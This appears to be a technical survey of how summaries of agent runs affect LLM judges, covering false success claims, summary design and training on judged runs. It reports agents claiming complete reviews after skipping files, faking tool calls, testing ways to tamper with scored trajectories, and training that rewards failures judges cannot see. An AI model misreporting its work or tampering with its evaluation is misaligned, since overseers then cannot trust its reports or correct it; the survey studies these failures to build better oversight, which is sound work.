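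An entry can have a source and still be incorrect. When Min and Chen asked Jev whether each entry was correct, its AUROC was only 0.733, and GPT-5.6 Luna's was 0.639. Both figures are imprecise because the sample had only 24 incorrect entries. Four of the failed runs followed entries that had support, so checking for sources would not have flagged them.

Ramnath and colleagues tested a similar method on dialogue summaries, with the model checking each sentence against the whole conversation. With the best prompt for each, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 68%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries a checker flags and the share of clean ones it passes, so guessing gives 50%.) On changed meanings, the category that includes the mushroom-to-tofu swap, they scored only 55% and 52%. Newer models may do better, and the annotators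 were somewhat strict about this category. But the conversations had at most 20 turns, so finding the right passage can't have been the main difficulty.

A checker's small error rate also adds up when one flagged claim is enough to reject a summary. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 64% of summaries that contain 20 correct claims. It makes more sense to check the flagged claim against the relevant part of the trajectory than to reject the whole summary.

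When the checker splits the summary into claims, it also has to make the order of events a separate claim, such as "the agent checked eligibility before it paid". Otherwise, "the agent checked eligibility" and "the agent paid the refund" can both be true even though the summary has them in the wrong order. A summary might also cite the step that confirmed a hotel booking, although the agent cancelled the booking ten steps later. The checker should therefore search for later steps that involve the same booking.

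Even a perfect checker of this kind would miss omissions. The summary of the two orders that leaves out step 21 would pass, because every statement in it is true.

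## Does the summarizer pass on the agent's own claims of success?

A summarizer can report a false success without inventing anything, by repeating the agent's claim as fact instead of attributing it to the agent. The evidence on this problem comes from studies of agents and judges, not summarizers. Agents make false claims often enough to matter, and judges sometimes accept those claims even when they can see the tool results.

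### How a claim turns into a fact

A trajectory mixes raw observations with the agent's narration (its reasoning, progress notes and messages to the user). Narration is much easier to summarize because the agent's final message is usually a few fluent sentences about the goal, while a tool result can be thousands of tokens of page code in which one value matters. In the two-orders example, the summarizer could copy "1182 is cancelled" directly, but "error: order locked" means little until the summarizer connects it with the customer's request.

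The final message also comes at the end of the transcript, where the instructions that Wang and colleagues tracked usually survived best. Length limits probably add to the problem, because attributing a claim to the agent takes more words than stating it as fact. These are reasons to expect summarizers to repeat the agent's claims, but they don't measure how often that happens.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, call an agent's final report unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required, but the trajectory doesn't support that conclusion. The summarizer repeats the false claim if its summary also states that the agent completed the task.

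Suppose an agent can't open the sales file that the user named, so it analyses a similar file from the web and doesn't mention the switch. Under this definition, its report is unfaithful even if every number is right for the substitute file. A summarizer that writes "the agent analysed the sales file" has passed on the agent's claim.

Some summarizers are more exposed to the agent's claims of success than others. The step-by-step summarizers in DigiData and NNetNav don't receive the agent's reasoning, but their input can still include a claim that is part of an action, such as a message the agent types. A summarizer that processes the whole transcript, like the one in Anthropic's monitoring system, receives all of the agent's narration.

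Agents can also make their narration look like an observation by faking tool calls. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites the evaluation group METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of fake tool calls. Some agents expected a scorer to read their trajectories and were testing ways to tamper with them.

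### How often are agents' claims false?

Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. Each job's files fit in the context window of every proprietary model. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs.

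A program checked the tool outputs to see which files each agent had opened. It used a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen one line that appeared in no other file. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with the list of opened and unopened files. Smyth and colleagues had also planted one to four defects in each set of files, and they checked whether the report mentioned the defects.

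| What happened | Share of runs | Planted defects the report missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were harder to find. But they did warn the reader in their reports. Among runs where the agent skipped files, the share with an explicit false claim ranged from 9.8% for Grok-4.6 to 73.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. But Grok-4.6 didn't mention the gap in another 65.9% of its runs with skipped files, so it was not especially honest.

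These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they used large, interconnected sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

False claims to have reviewed everything are particularly hard for a summarizer to catch. If an agent skips some files but writes that it reviewed all 240 proofs, no line in the transcript contradicts it. The summarizer would have to compare the list of files with everything the agent opened to find the ones that never appear in a tool result.

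A summarizer may also write what it expects to find. In a side test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a defective step and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it had restated the step in its correct form without noting the change, and said that every step was justified. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. A summarizer that has read a hundred ordinary refund cases could plausibly reconstruct the next one in the same way.

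The closest thing to a summarizer in the study is an agent that writes up the work of subagents, the agents to which it delegates parts of the job. Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate in one set of 600 runs and prohibited delegation in another. Delegation cut the share of runs with explicit false claims from 34.5% to 16.3%, largely because more reviews were complete. But among incomplete reviews, the share in which the agent either claimed completeness or hid the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The experiment doesn't show whether the main agents were repeating false claims by their subagents. Anthropic has acknowledged, in a document that Smyth and colleagues quote, that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", but the quoted passage doesn't include a rate.

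Agents sometimes claim success falsely even on tasks that weren't designed to produce false claims. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, where agents handle simulated airline, retail and telecom customers and a program checks the final state of the database. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (35.6%) ended with a message that claimed success, which Advani calls a false success. Another 753 ended with an honest message, such as an admission that the agent couldn't make the change, and the rest were unclear. Advani sorted the runs using keyword patterns, and the results matched a human check of 200 runs 91.5% of the time.

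False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. A summarizer of such a run reads several paragraphs supporting the false claim. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. That may explain the low share, but one domain isn't enough to establish it.

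Advani also studied AppWorld, where some agents end a run by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. These agents used older models such as GPT-4o. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status.

For a judge, the more useful number is how many claims of success are false. The published counts allow a rough estimate:

| Setting | Claims of success | False claims | Share that is false |
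|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (tau2-bench) | Up to 8,762 | 616 | At least 7% |
| File reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | Up to 775 | 409 | At least 53% |
| Personal apps (AppWorld) | 2,014 | 1,425 | 71% |

The first two rows assume that whenever an agent did the work, it also claimed to have done it. The tau2-bench figure also leaves out the unclear messages.

The low rate on tau2-bench may be the most misleading. A pipeline that accepted every claim of success there would be right about 93% of those claims, so its overall agreement with the true outcomes could look excellent even though it passed all 616 false successes.

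### Judges can accept false claims without a summarizer

Lù and colleagues describe two such errors by GPT-4o judges on web tasks. In one, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row, an energy drink, but wrote in its reasoning that this was the item in the second row and second column. The judge had no screenshot to check this against and passed the run.

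In the other, the user wanted a search filter with a particular ID. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was active. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation and passed the run. If a summarizer had written "the agent applied the filter", even a more careful judge would have had no reason to doubt it.

Judges also report false successes that the agent never claimed. Another user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and reported finding it, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Removing the agent's claims would not have prevented that error.

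Advani tested judges more systematically, on about 95 false successes and 105 true ones from tau2-bench. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence level, and Advani converted these into a failure score. Advani measured how well the scores separated the two groups using AUROC, which is the probability that a random false success gets a higher failure score than a random true success, with ties counting as half.

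For example, suppose two false successes score 0.7 and 0.2, and two true successes score 0.4 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a false success with a true one, and the false success scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with an average of 0.5 for guessing.

| Judge | Full transcript | Without the closing message | Without any of the agent's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
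| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

Two other prompts, a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, did no better. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65. Three of the judges also received the task's full specification, including the expected actions, and the best of those three scored 0.632.

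Advani thinks the judges did badly because they treat confident closing language as evidence of success. The table supports this only weakly. Four of the five judges improved when the closing message was removed, but with about 200 runs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.08. Every judge was still close to guessing without any narration, so false claims can't be the only reason they did badly. The judges may have been too weak for the task, and newer models may do better. The judges may also have lacked important details if they read the same shortened transcripts as the paper's trained classifiers, with tool results cut to 300 characters. A simple classifier trained on labelled runs reached about 0.83 on new tasks, so the text did contain useful signals.

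Advani also found that judges gave honest failures higher failure scores than false successes, although both had failed. The agents' claims of success may have misled the judges, but the pattern also appeared when the judges couldn't see the closing message, so something else about the runs must explain part of it. For example, an honest failure may include a transfer to a human agent, which is an obvious sign that the agent didn't finish.

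A small test by Advani gives better evidence because it changed only the agent's closing message and left every tool call as it was. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success. For example, it changed a report that a refund needed manual approval into a report that the refund had gone through. Among the 45 runs with explicit signs of failure, the rewrite flipped the verdicts of both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 cases (24%). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 14% to 39%. Advani also didn't test messages that were reworded but still honest, so a few of the flips may have come from the rewording itself.

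### A randomized test that found no effect

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, ran a much larger experiment on code and found no sign that agents' messages mislead judges. The experiment used patches (proposed code changes) from 21 agent configurations for 100 real software issues, giving 2,100 agent-issue pairs. The judge had to decide whether each patch resolved the issue, and the project's tests determined the right answer.

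Each judge assessed every patch in three versions: alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. The unrelated message controls for the effect of adding text. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the agent's own final message changed the share of failed patches that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Compared with no message (95% interval) | Compared with an unrelated message |
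|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 (−4.16 to +0.99) | −1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 (−2.84 to +1.67) | +0.24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 (−1.83 to +3.51) | +0.73 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. With about 820 failed patches per judge, the intervals make an average increase of more than about 3.5 points unlikely. The judges also had plenty of room to accept more failed patches. In Li's main analysis, where they saw only patches, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted 66% of the typical agent's failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%.

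Those high rates show that failed work can convince judges without any narration. On the same issues, the judges' acceptance rate for failed patches was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Li expected final messages to raise false acceptance by different amounts for different agents, but found no reliable evidence that the messages explain these differences.

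Li and Advani may have got different results for several reasons. The most important possible reason for pipelines is that Li's judges could read the patch itself. If the message claims that a function handles empty input and it doesn't, the judge can check the code. A judge can't do that with only a summary such as "the agent fixed the function and confirmed that it handles empty input". Li also notes that the result doesn't rule out an effect when judges see a full trajectory.

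The two experiments also changed the messages differently. Advani turned admissions of failure into claims of success, while Li only added a message or replaced it with an unrelated one. A patch already implies that the agent thinks it has solved the problem, so a message saying so gives the judge little new information. In customer service, the judge would learn very different things from "I couldn't process the refund" and "your refund is on its way". Li's judges were also mostly newer than Advani's.

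Li's result therefore doesn't show that repeating the agent's claims in a summary is harmless. When the summary keeps only the claim, Mohammadi's result for a reply-only judge is a better guide. That judge couldn't detect faults that left the reply unchanged.

### Leaving out the final message

Xue and colleagues kept the final response out of WebJudge's input because of hallucinations and because some agents don't return one. They also note that models can favour text written by models, but consider this less of a concern for WebJudge because it mainly evaluates screenshots. A judge that reads only a summary lacks this protection, since all of its evidence is model-written text.

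Leaving out the agent's final message can deprive the judge of information it needs. If the user asked a question, the answer may appear nowhere else. In the two-orders example, the agent's false assurance to the customer is itself a fault, and a judge can't penalize it without knowing what the agent told her. Although the message records what the agent told the user, it is poor evidence of what the agent did.

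### How to measure repeated claims

None of these studies reports how often a summarizer restates an agent's false claim as fact. Min and Chen counted the summary entries that had no source in the tool outputs. That count probably includes some repeated claims, but it doesn't separate them from plans and invented details.

Advani's rewriting test could be extended to measure the rate directly:

1. Take failed runs and write two final messages for each, one that honestly reports the failure and one that claims success. Keep every action and tool result the same.
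2. Have the summarizer write several summaries of each version.
3. Check whether each summary restates the false claim as fact, attributes it to the agent, contradicts it or leaves it out.
4. Have the same judge assess each summary and each full transcript, with the same instructions.

A third version, with the honest message paraphrased, would show how much rewording alone changes verdicts. The experiment should also include a version that edits the agent's earlier reasoning to match the false message. Otherwise, the summarizer might recognize the message as false from a leftover note such as "the order is locked, so I can't cancel it."

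Let c be the share of summaries that restate the false claim as fact, p₁ the judge's pass rate for those summaries, and p₀ its pass rate for the others. The false-pass rate with the dishonest message is c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀. If c is 0.3, p₁ is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.1, the rate is 34%. The honest message contains no false claim to restate, so its rate would be about 10%, which means the lie adds about 24 percentage points.

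Some of that increase might occur without a summarizer. Suppose the full-context judge passes 12% of the failed runs with the honest message and 20% with the false one. The false message adds 8 points for this judge, so summarizing accounts for the other 16. Comparing the two judges only on runs with the false message, 34% and 20%, would give a difference of 14 points, which also reflects how the judges differ on runs with the honest message.

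The experiment would need about 155 failed runs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 10 percentage points in false passes, if changing the message changes the verdict on 20% of runs. It should also include successful runs whose final message is changed to wrongly report a failure. If the pipeline then marks those runs as failed, its verdicts depend on what the agent wrote even when the tool results show that the work was done.

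## Which design choices keep the evidence in the summary?

Designers can change what the summarizer writes, attach original evidence to the summary, check the finished text, or train the summarizer. The experiments below tested these methods on agents that continue their own work or on estimates of benchmark scores. None measured whether the methods improve the verdicts of a judge that reads the summary, so applying the results to judging is partly guesswork.

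### Fixed fields and no verdicts

The simplest way to keep the evidence in a summary is to give the summarizer a form to fill in and forbid it to comment on whether the agent succeeded. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for software agents in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*. They wanted to estimate an agent's score on a whole benchmark from its results on a tenth of the tasks, and they used summaries of other agents' past runs to help choose those tasks.

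The summarizer receives the task, the agent's actions, the patch it submitted and the benchmark's reference patch, which is a known solution. It fills in four fields: the task goal, the context explored, the edits executed and an overview of the path. Its instructions are to describe observable actions and edits without inferring correctness or unobserved reasoning.

Banning verdicts should make the summary less likely to repeat the agent's claims. Instead of "the agent fixed the bug," the summary would say "the agent changed the date comparison and ran the tests, and two failed." Fixed fields make it harder to omit a whole category of information, because its field would be blank. Both measures cost almost nothing because they use the same model call.

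The summaries did contain useful information. When Duan and colleagues stopped using them to select tasks, the average error in the estimated scores rose from 4.1 to 5.4 percentage points. But the summaries were poor at separating successes from failures. Duan and colleagues converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Among runs on the same task, the average distance between a passing run and a failing one exceeded the average distance between runs with the same outcome by 0.033 for the submitted patches but only 0.005 for the summaries. For the field on edits alone, the difference was 0.020.

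This is weak evidence against the format, because an embedding can fail to capture the one sentence a judge would notice. Giving the judge the patch or the test results along with the summary still makes sense.

The choice of fields also affects which evidence the summary keeps. Min and Chen collected 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction summaries, and 21 of them ask for decisions or next steps, but a judge's summarizer shouldn't have a field for next steps.

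*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes a judge that works from a structured summary. In this adaptation of WebJudge, one model lists the milestones a task should reach, and another describes what changed between each screenshot and the next. The judge reads the task, the milestones and the descriptions, then returns a verdict with the status of each milestone. This should make a missing step easy to spot. It helps less with side effects. If an agent asked to cancel order 1182 also cancels order 1183, no milestone covers the second cancellation.

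### Separate fields for errors, side effects and claims

Summaries that focus on the agent's goal tend to leave out side effects, so a designer can ask for them in a separate field. A second field can list errors, and a third can list the agent's unverified claims. Each statement can also be labeled "observed" if a tool or screen returned the information, or "asserted" if only the agent's word supports it. The labels are meant to keep the summary from repeating the agent's claims as fact.

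The error field works better with definitions than with a general request to note any problems. Mohammadi's categories of fault would make a good checklist: a tool call with an argument that appears nowhere in the goal or any earlier observation, an action that conflicts with something an earlier observation established, and a final reply that asserts something no observation supports. Each definition specifies which parts of the transcript to compare. Precise wording also matters because Chu found that a vague sentence about approvals led models to invent restrictions.

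If each statement in the summary cites a step in the transcript, a program can label the statement's source without using a model, because the transcript records whether a tool, the agent or the user produced each message. If the agent typed a fake tool result into its own message, the program would correctly label it as coming from the agent.

An unverified claim isn't necessarily false. *GENMEM* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which turns past runs into lessons for an agent's memory, separates unverified attempts from correct and failed ones. But Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 33% of clean runs, despite explicit instructions that being unable to verify something isn't evidence of a fault. A summary full of claims labelled "asserted" could similarly lead a judge to fail good runs.

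An error field adds little text, but it can mislead the judge. If the summarizer misses an error, it writes "Errors: none", whereas an ordinary summary would only leave the error out.

### Citations to steps

Citing a step number for each statement doesn't prevent unfaithful statements, but it lets someone find them without searching the whole record.

*From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a 2026 keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a system for human reviewers called Automated Information Triage. Experts first settle the success criteria, milestones and rubrics. Transcript scanners, analysis of the run's artefacts and language model judges then produce a narrative of the run, identify its key decision points and link evidence to its source. The abstract reports no results and leaves open where assistance for reviewers should end and automated judgement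 should begin.

A citation helps an automated judge only if the judge can open the cited step. Otherwise it can't tell a correct step number from a wrong one, and the number may simply make the statement look more reliable. Opening four steps of 1,000 tokens would add only about 4,000 units to the 112,000 the pipeline used in the earlier example, not counting any text the judge has to reread. But a judge that can open steps may not do so. Raj and colleagues found that a judge free to search a 100,000-token log answered after reading about a fifth of it.

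A designer can have another model check the citations instead of relying on the judge to look them up. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that test computer systems for security weaknesses, does this with the claims its judges make. Two judges review the same evidence separately. A verifier then receives each review's claim and the excerpts it cites, but not the score. If the excerpts don't fully support the claim, the case goes to an adjudicator. The same arrangement would suit statements in a summary. *ATOBench* also addresses repeated claims by counting a claim from the agent's report in the agent's favour only if something outside the report corroborates it.

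Citations point only to steps that the summarizer included. If it left out one bad step in a run of 120, a reader who opened five steps at random would find that step about 4% of the time.

### Raw text attached by a program

A summarizer can misquote an error message or an amount, whereas a program that copies the text can't. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, use this idea to summarize the runs of hacking agents, so that another model can diagnose what went wrong. Their published algorithm works as follows:

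1. A program splits the log into numbered steps, each with the agent's thought, its action and the raw observation.
2. It groups the steps into chunks and gives each chunk a preview of the thoughts and observations in the previous one.
3. A model summarizes the chunks in parallel. For each step, it returns the step number, a short version of the thought and a short version of the observation. If the observation is too long to include, it writes a tag with a brief description instead.
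4. The program merges the results by step number and inserts a placeholder for any step that the model skipped.
5. For each tag, the program looks up the raw observation by its step number and attaches it.

In the two-orders example, the model might tag step 22 as "error from the cancellation tool", and the program would attach "error: order locked". The model decides what to tag, so it can still overlook an important result. But the merge in the fourth step offers some protection against omissions. If the model skipped step 21, the judge would see a gap at that number, which an ordinary prose summary would hide.

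A judge would need different material from what the algorithm returns, which is the thoughts and observations without the actions. At step 21, the order number is in the action, and the tool might return only "cancelled". The thoughts can also contain the agent's false claims. The version in the paper's main text suits a judge better because it keeps every action exactly and attaches at most three raw observations per run.

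Attaching raw text makes the judge's input longer. Adding three observations of 10,000 tokens each to a 2,000-token summary would produce an input of 32,000 tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues saw accuracy fall sharply beyond that length. Attaching only the relevant lines avoids this, but a model or a search then has to choose them.

Raw text isn't always more useful than a summary. Min and Chen tested a method that keeps selected tool calls and results without writing a summary. Agents that continued from these excerpts succeeded 2 to 14 percentage points less often than agents that continued from written summaries. A judge's task differs from an agent's, but a judge would also have to make sense of disconnected fragments.

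### A second model that deletes unsupported entries

The source checker that Min and Chen used to study compaction summaries can also prune them. The checking model, Jev, estimates the probability that each entry has a source, and the program deletes every entry below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent continues from the pruned summary, which is also an input to the next one.

Min and Chen tested this on 168 AppWorld tasks and 95 tasks from OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work, with three attempts at each task. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts.

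| Tasks and agent | Full history | Summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The largest improvement is 15 more tasks out of 168. The smallest is two more out of 95, which could easily be chance, and in that setting the average success rate over single attempts fell by one point.

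The checker should be a different model from the summarizer. When the model that wrote the summaries also checked them, agents did worse than with unpruned summaries in three of the four settings. That model also changed its answer on 8.6% of entries over five repeats of the same requests, compared with 2.1% for Jev.

Much of the checker's benefit may not carry over to judging, because about 60% of the entries it deleted were open tasks or pending requests, which a judge's summary shouldn't contain anyway. The checker also deletes true statements. In a sample of decisions and open tasks, it kept only 64.2% of the entries that had a source. It did better on exact identifiers, keeping 93% to 97% of all of them.

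Deleting true statements could do more harm than leaving in invented ones. In the earlier example where 5% of summaries contained an invented fault, the judge caught about 30 of 50 faulty runs, with 133 false alarms. A checker that deleted every invented fault would reduce the false alarms to 95. But if it also deleted 36% of the true reports of faults, the judge would catch about 20 faulty runs, and paired discrimination would fall from 0.46 to 0.31. The checker would have to keep 95% of the true reports to hold paired discrimination at 0.46. The 36% may be too high, since reports of faults often contain exact values.

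Some true reports would also fail the test by design. "The agent told the customer that 1182 was cancelled" comes from the agent's message, which Min and Chen don't count as evidence. "The agent never checked eligibility" describes something that didn't happen, so no tool output contains it. A checker for judging would have to accept the agent's messages as evidence of what it claimed and the user's messages as evidence of what they asked for. Min and Chen didn't evaluate conversations with several user messages. Marking a doubtful entry may be safer than removing it, because the judge can then look at the source.

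### Training the summarizer

Training can make a summarizer better at choosing what to keep. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents that summarize their own history and continue from the summary. A run earns a reward if the agent completes the task correctly, and training applies this reward to both the agent's actions and its summaries. They chose not to reward summary quality separately, because a hand-written measure might not match what the agent needs.

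Claude Opus 5 later compared summaries from 79 samples with the record of the run and scored them from 0 to 5 on a rubric of faithfulness and usefulness. The baseline model had also gone through reinforcement learning, but without summaries.

| What the rubric measures | Trained without summaries | CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the task's requirements | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Records the current state accurately | 3.28 | 3.53 |
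| Keeps failures and their diagnoses | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Gives valid next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Helps the agent continue | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Total | 3.30 | 3.52 |

The overall gain of 0.22 is small (95% interval 0.02 to 0.42), but the share of scores of 2 or lower fell from 22.2% to 11.9%. The record of failures, which a judge would need most, improved by only 0.10. This makes sense because the reward is for finishing the task, and an agent that has already fixed a mistake can often do that without remembering the mistake.

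These scores don't isolate the effect of training the CompactionRL model to write summaries, because it also learned to work from them. Li and colleagues tested that effect separately by leaving the summary text out of the training. For a 106-billion-parameter model, including the text raised success from 64.5% to 66.4% on a sample of 200 real software issues and from 21.7% to 26.2% on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The summaries also got longer when the training included their text and shorter when it didn't.

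Training the larger model took 1,472 GPU-hours, although this covered the whole agent. Choosing a better summarizer can help nearly as much as training. A smaller agent solved 50.5% of the software issues when it wrote its own summaries, 55.5% when another model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote them, and 56.0% after it was trained with CompactionRL.

When a summarizer writes for a judge, it would be more suitable to reward it when the judge reaches the correct verdict on runs with known outcomes. That requires many labelled runs, and the summarizer might learn to hint at the verdict in its wording, which would defeat the purpose of banning verdicts from the summary.

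### The two orders again

The table shows the summary of the two orders rewritten with fields, labels, citations and raw results, assuming that the tool returned "order 1183: cancelled" at step 21 and that the final message is step 23.

| Field | Statement | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer asked the agent to cancel order 1182 and keep order 1183. | First message | User's request |
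| Action | The agent called the cancellation tool for order 1183. Raw result: "order 1183: cancelled". | Step 21 | Observed |
| Error | The agent called the cancellation tool for order 1182. Raw result: "error: order locked". | Step 22 | Observed |
| Side effect | Order 1183 is cancelled, and no later step restores it. | Steps 21–23 | Observed |
| Unverified claim | The agent told the customer that order 1182 was cancelled. No tool result confirms this. | Step 23 | Asserted |

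The statements alone are about twice as long as the accurate prose version. They contain no verdict, but they include all the evidence the judge needs to mark the run as failed.

If the summarizer had missed step 21, the action and the side effect would both be missing from the summary, and a source checker wouldn't reveal the gap. To find an omission, a model has to start from the trajectory. *AgentEHR* (2026), a paper on agents that work on patient records, includes a prompt for an auditor that receives the complete trajectory, its summary and the correct answer. The summarizer uses the auditor's output as lessons.

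Auditing every run this way would defeat the purpose of the pipeline. In the earlier cost example, the auditor would read 102,000 tokens, and the total would be more than twice the cost of full-context judging. It is more practical to audit a sample, find out what the summarizer tends to leave out, and change its fields accordingly.

A program can also list every tool call that changes data, with its arguments and result. In the two-orders example, this list would show the cancellation of order 1183 even if the summarizer had skipped it. This works well for a shop with a few dozen known tools, but less well for an agent that types shell commands, because a program can't always tell which commands change something. The list also doesn't show checks that the agent should have made but didn't.

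## What happens when the verdict is used to train the agent?

Developers can train an agent to imitate only the runs that the judge passed, or they can use each verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning. Either way, the agent can learn faults that the judge can't see in the summaries. The harm depends less on how many verdicts are wrong than on whether the judge tends to pass a particular kind of failure.

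### Training on the runs that passed

When a developer keeps only the runs a judge marks as successful, the share of failed runs in the kept data is one minus the judge's precision on success. For the two Llama 3.3 70B judges compared earlier on web tasks, that share is 47.5% for the judge that read summaries and 32.3% for the one that read the agent's actions, reasoning and last page. Lù and colleagues consider even the lower figure a serious problem, because an agent trained on this data would learn to reproduce the failures. Recall affects only how many good runs the developer keeps, so a strict judge is acceptable if new runs are easy to generate.

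Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. The agents in that benchmark succeeded in about 27% of runs. The published figures imply that the summary judge passed about 27% of the failed runs and the simpler judge about 14%. The table shows how precision would change with weaker or stronger agents if each judge's error rates stayed the same.

| Agent's true success rate | Failed runs in the data kept by the summary judge | Failed runs in the data kept by the simpler judge |
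|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 61% |
| 27% | 47.5% | 32.3% |
| 60% | 18% | 10% |

Filtering therefore works worst on hard tasks, where the developer has the fewest good examples to begin with.

The failures that the judge passes tend to be the kinds that summaries leave out. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests. It succeeds in 500 and fails in 400 in ways that the summaries usually mention. In the other 100 it pays the refund without checking eligibility, which the summaries usually leave out. If the judge passes 85% of the successes, 15% of the failures that are usually mentioned and 80% of the unchecked refunds, it keeps 425, 60 and 80 runs for training. Failures drop from 50% of the data to 25%, but unchecked refunds rise from 10% to 14%.

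Suppose the trained agent reproduces this mix exactly, and the developer filters its new runs and trains again. Real training wouldn't copy the mix so precisely, but it would shift the agent's behavior in the same direction.

| Type of run | At the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 50% | 75.2% | 83.2% | 85.4% |
| Failure that summaries usually mention | 40% | 10.6% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
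| Unchecked refund | 10% | 14.2% | 14.7% | 14.2% |

After three rounds, nearly all of the remaining failures are unchecked refunds. The judge would pass 84% of the agent's runs and only 85% of a perfect agent's, so the developer can see almost no sign in the scores that anything is wrong.

### The verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, let t be the share of good runs that the judge passes, u the share of bad runs that it passes, and p the true success rate of some strategy. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the strategy's expected reward is:

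t × p + u × (1 − p) = u + (t − u)p

With t = 0.85 and u = 0.15, a strategy that succeeds half the time earns an average reward of 0.50, and one that succeeds 80% of the time earns 0.71. The errors shrink the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.21, but the better strategy still earns more. The better of any two strategies will earn more as long as t is greater than u and t and u are the same for every strategy.

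In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and applied an equivalent formula to group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In this common training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Every strategy's expected reward includes u, so subtracting the average removes it, and t − u determines the strength of the signal. When t − u is zero, the reward carries no information, and when it is negative, training reinforces failure. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derived this boundary mathematically and reproduced it on programming tasks with artificial errors in the rewards.

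By this measure, the summary judge from the web benchmark is only somewhat worse than the simpler judge. Its t − u is about 0.55, compared with 0.65, so if errors are evenly spread, its training signal is about 15% weaker.

Training can tolerate a lot of evenly spread error, though how much varies by model. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for only 30%.

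The type of error matters too. In a programming experiment where t − u was 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors rejected good programs and 14.6 when most errors accepted bad ones, compared with 20.8 without errors. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained agents to operate computers and phones, and also found that false passes did more harm than false rejections. They suggest that a positive reward gives the agent more specific guidance, so a wrong one distorts learning more.

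### When the reward favours a hidden failure

The formula assumes that the judge passes every kind of failure at the same rate. Summaries break this assumption if they regularly leave out one kind of failure, as the earlier evidence on quiet, successful-looking steps suggests they might.

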